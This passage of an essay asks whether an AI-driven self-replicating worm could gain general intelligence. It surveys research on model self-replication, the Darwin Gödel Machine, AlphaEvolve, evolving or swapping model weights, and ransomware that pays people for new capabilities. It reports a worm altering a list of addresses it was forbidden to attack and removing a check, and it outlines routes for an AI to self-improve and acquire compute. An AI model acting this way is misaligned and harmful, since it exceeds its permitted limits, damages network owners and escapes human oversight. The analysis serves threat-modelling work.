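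The changes to the worm's code are closer to what the claim requires. Guan and colleagues sometimes saw the worm rewrite its code when something blocked it, though they had not told it to improve itself. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* describes two cases. In one, the worm altered a list of addresses that the researchers had forbidden it to attack. In the other, a faulty check was making new copies crash on certain machines, so the parent copy found and removed the check, then tried again successfully.

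The second case is a repair that none of Slammer's 75,000 copies could have made. If the new copy keeps such a change and passes it on, the change is heritable, and it is far more likely to be useful than a random mutation. A worm that made and kept thousands of useful changes would accumulate functions without a programmer. An occasional repair is far less than that, but it means we can no longer reliably judge what a worm can do from earlier worms, which copied themselves faithfully.

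### Borrowed ability and grown ability

A program's ability is borrowed if someone else produced it and the program only carries or calls it, and grown if it comes from the program's own spreading, selection or learning. The claim that a worm could become intelligent by spreading is about grown ability.

Pan and colleagues put 32 models into the same supporting software, which helps show how much of the ability comes from the model. Success rates ranged from zero to 70% and rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a general test of language models. The correlation was 0.694, so LiveBench scores account for about half of the variation in success (0.694² ≈ 0.48). No model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

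The Palisade tests show the same thing over time. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81%, while OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The success rates rose because developers trained better models, not because the models spread between computers.

The opposite test is to let a program spread and see whether it improves. In the Toronto runs, the number of captured machines rose steadily at first, then levelled off. One would expect this if the copies stayed equally capable and the easy targets ran out, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement, which could have gone unnoticed as the remaining targets got harder. A cleaner experiment would put a late copy and a fresh copy of the original on two identical new networks. If the late copy did clearly better, it would have gained something generally useful.

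A defender of the claim can reply that adapting to new targets is already a form of general ability, wherever it came from. The best evidence for this comes from three machines whose weaknesses became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received published information about these weaknesses while running and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Using new information to do an unfamiliar task without practice is a sign of intelligence by Chollet's definition.

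The reply is partly right. The information included instructions for exploiting two of the three weaknesses, so the worm did not have to invent a method for those. It still had to apply the instructions to a particular machine, which no earlier worm could have done. The targets were all variations on one kind of task, but the model inside the worm had much broader abilities, such as summarising a contract or explaining a proof.

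A worm that carries such a model therefore has some general ability, which is no less real or dangerous for coming from the model. But the worm already had this ability when it was released. After a week of spreading, there were about 21 copies, each relying on the same weights as the first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program might still become much more capable by improving everything around a fixed model. The best-known experiment on this is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

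Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
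4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same, but the agents had gained tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a single passage instead of a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best.

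Zhang and colleagues found that progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. The system also did worse when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive. The first result suggests that the agents were getting better at improving themselves, which is the highest of Yampolskiy's three levels of self-change, at least on a small scale.

The researchers also put different models into the original agent and the best evolved agent, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

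| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Changing the model made almost no difference to the original agent, while the evolved tools tripled the newer Claude model's score, so the weights don't account for everything these agents could do. This experiment offers the strongest support for accumulation so far, because adding functions one at a time more than doubled what a fixed model could achieve. The gain was smaller for o3-mini, which shows that the tools' value also depends on the model using them.

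People supplied much of what made this possible. They wrote the first agent and the procedure for choosing parents, which the system could not change. They also chose the tasks, all of which came with tests for checking the answers. The models ran on companies' hardware for a fee, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. A trained model wrote the new functions and fitted them in; they did not come from other programs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's capabilities limit the system, and they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

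The improvement was also measured only on programming tasks, so we don't know whether the agents got better at anything else. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it had not merely learned one test. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the original's 20%.

A worm could use the same method with its success at spreading as the score. The Avida experiments suggest that it would get better at whatever the score rewarded, in this case spreading. If it did so by becoming a better programmer, it would gain a broad ability as a side effect, because programming is useful for many other tasks. This is probably the most plausible way for a worm to grow some general ability of its own. It would still need a capable model to begin with, and each round of testing would use computing power and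 create activity that defenders could notice.

Later systems leave fewer parts fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This removes one of the limits that people had set in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the system still needs a way to tell whether an edit has helped.

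### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs to solve problems that people set. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also improved how Google assigns work to its computers, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

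In the last result, a system built on Gemini slightly reduced the time needed to train Gemini, which is a small feedback loop. If every round of the loop cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it, and later savings would probably be harder to find. Faster training also does not by itself make a model more intelligent. Google's engineers had to put the faster calculation into use and decide what to do with the time it saved.

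People also wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators. It works on problems whose answers a computer can score automatically, for example by counting multiplications or timing a program. General intelligence is much harder to score automatically.

### Evolving the weights or replacing them

A worm could in principle evolve its model's weights directly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a language model might reproduce, including copying its weights with mutations and training a new model on its output. Hintze found that small language models could replicate and evolve, and that selection improved them.

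Two of Hintze's findings count against the idea that such evolution would lead to general intelligence. The models adapted to narrow niches, as expected if selection rewards whatever works in a particular environment. Selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. A model that did so would copy itself as faithfully as Conficker did and might then stop evolving. Hintze considers reproduction by teaching technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

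Replacing the model with a better one would be far easier. Developers regularly publish new open-weight models, and a worm could download one and delete its old one. The Palisade results suggest that the worm might become more capable and also need less memory. Qwen3.5, with 122 billion weights, copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts, while the newer Qwen3.6, with only 27 billion, did so in 33%. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model takes up 54 gigabytes, which a 20-megabit-per-second connection could download in six hours.

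The worm's tools might well keep working after it switches to a newer model, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved tools worked even better with a newer Claude model. To recognise a better model, the worm could use the test scores that developers publish or try the model on its own tasks. So this route is quite realistic, and could make a worm much more dangerous over a few years without any work by its author.

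However, the worm would never be more capable than the best published model that its stolen hardware could run. Its ability would rise in steps, whenever someone released a better model. If developers published a generally intelligent model, the worm could quickly become generally intelligent by downloading it, but so could a program that had never spread beyond one computer.

### Ransomware that pays people to improve it

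In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger described self-improving ransomware that would pay people for new capabilities. The scenario was weak then because ordinary ransomware could not decide what it needed, explain this to a programmer or judge the work, so a seller could have taken the money and delivered nothing. A program with a capable language model could do all three to some extent. AISI's finding that models are relatively good at obtaining money and computing power, at least in simulations, also makes the scenario more plausible.

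Money would also ease the hardware problem. Repeating the training of GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about 14.6 million chip-hours on rented H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $29 million, which a very successful ransomware operation might be able to raise. But the program would also need a design, data and skilled staff. A company renting out that much hardware would want to know who the customer was, and investigators can often trace cryptocurrency payments.

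If the program hired experts to build it a more intelligent model, it would no longer satisfy the claim, because the experts would be designing it to be intelligent. The harder case is a program that buys hundreds of small tools from programmers who don't know what the tools are for. None of the programmers would intend to create an intelligence, and the program would keep gaining functions as long as it could pay. But something would have to choose the tools, test them and decide when to use each one. In any version that could work today, a language model would do this, using abilities it got from training.
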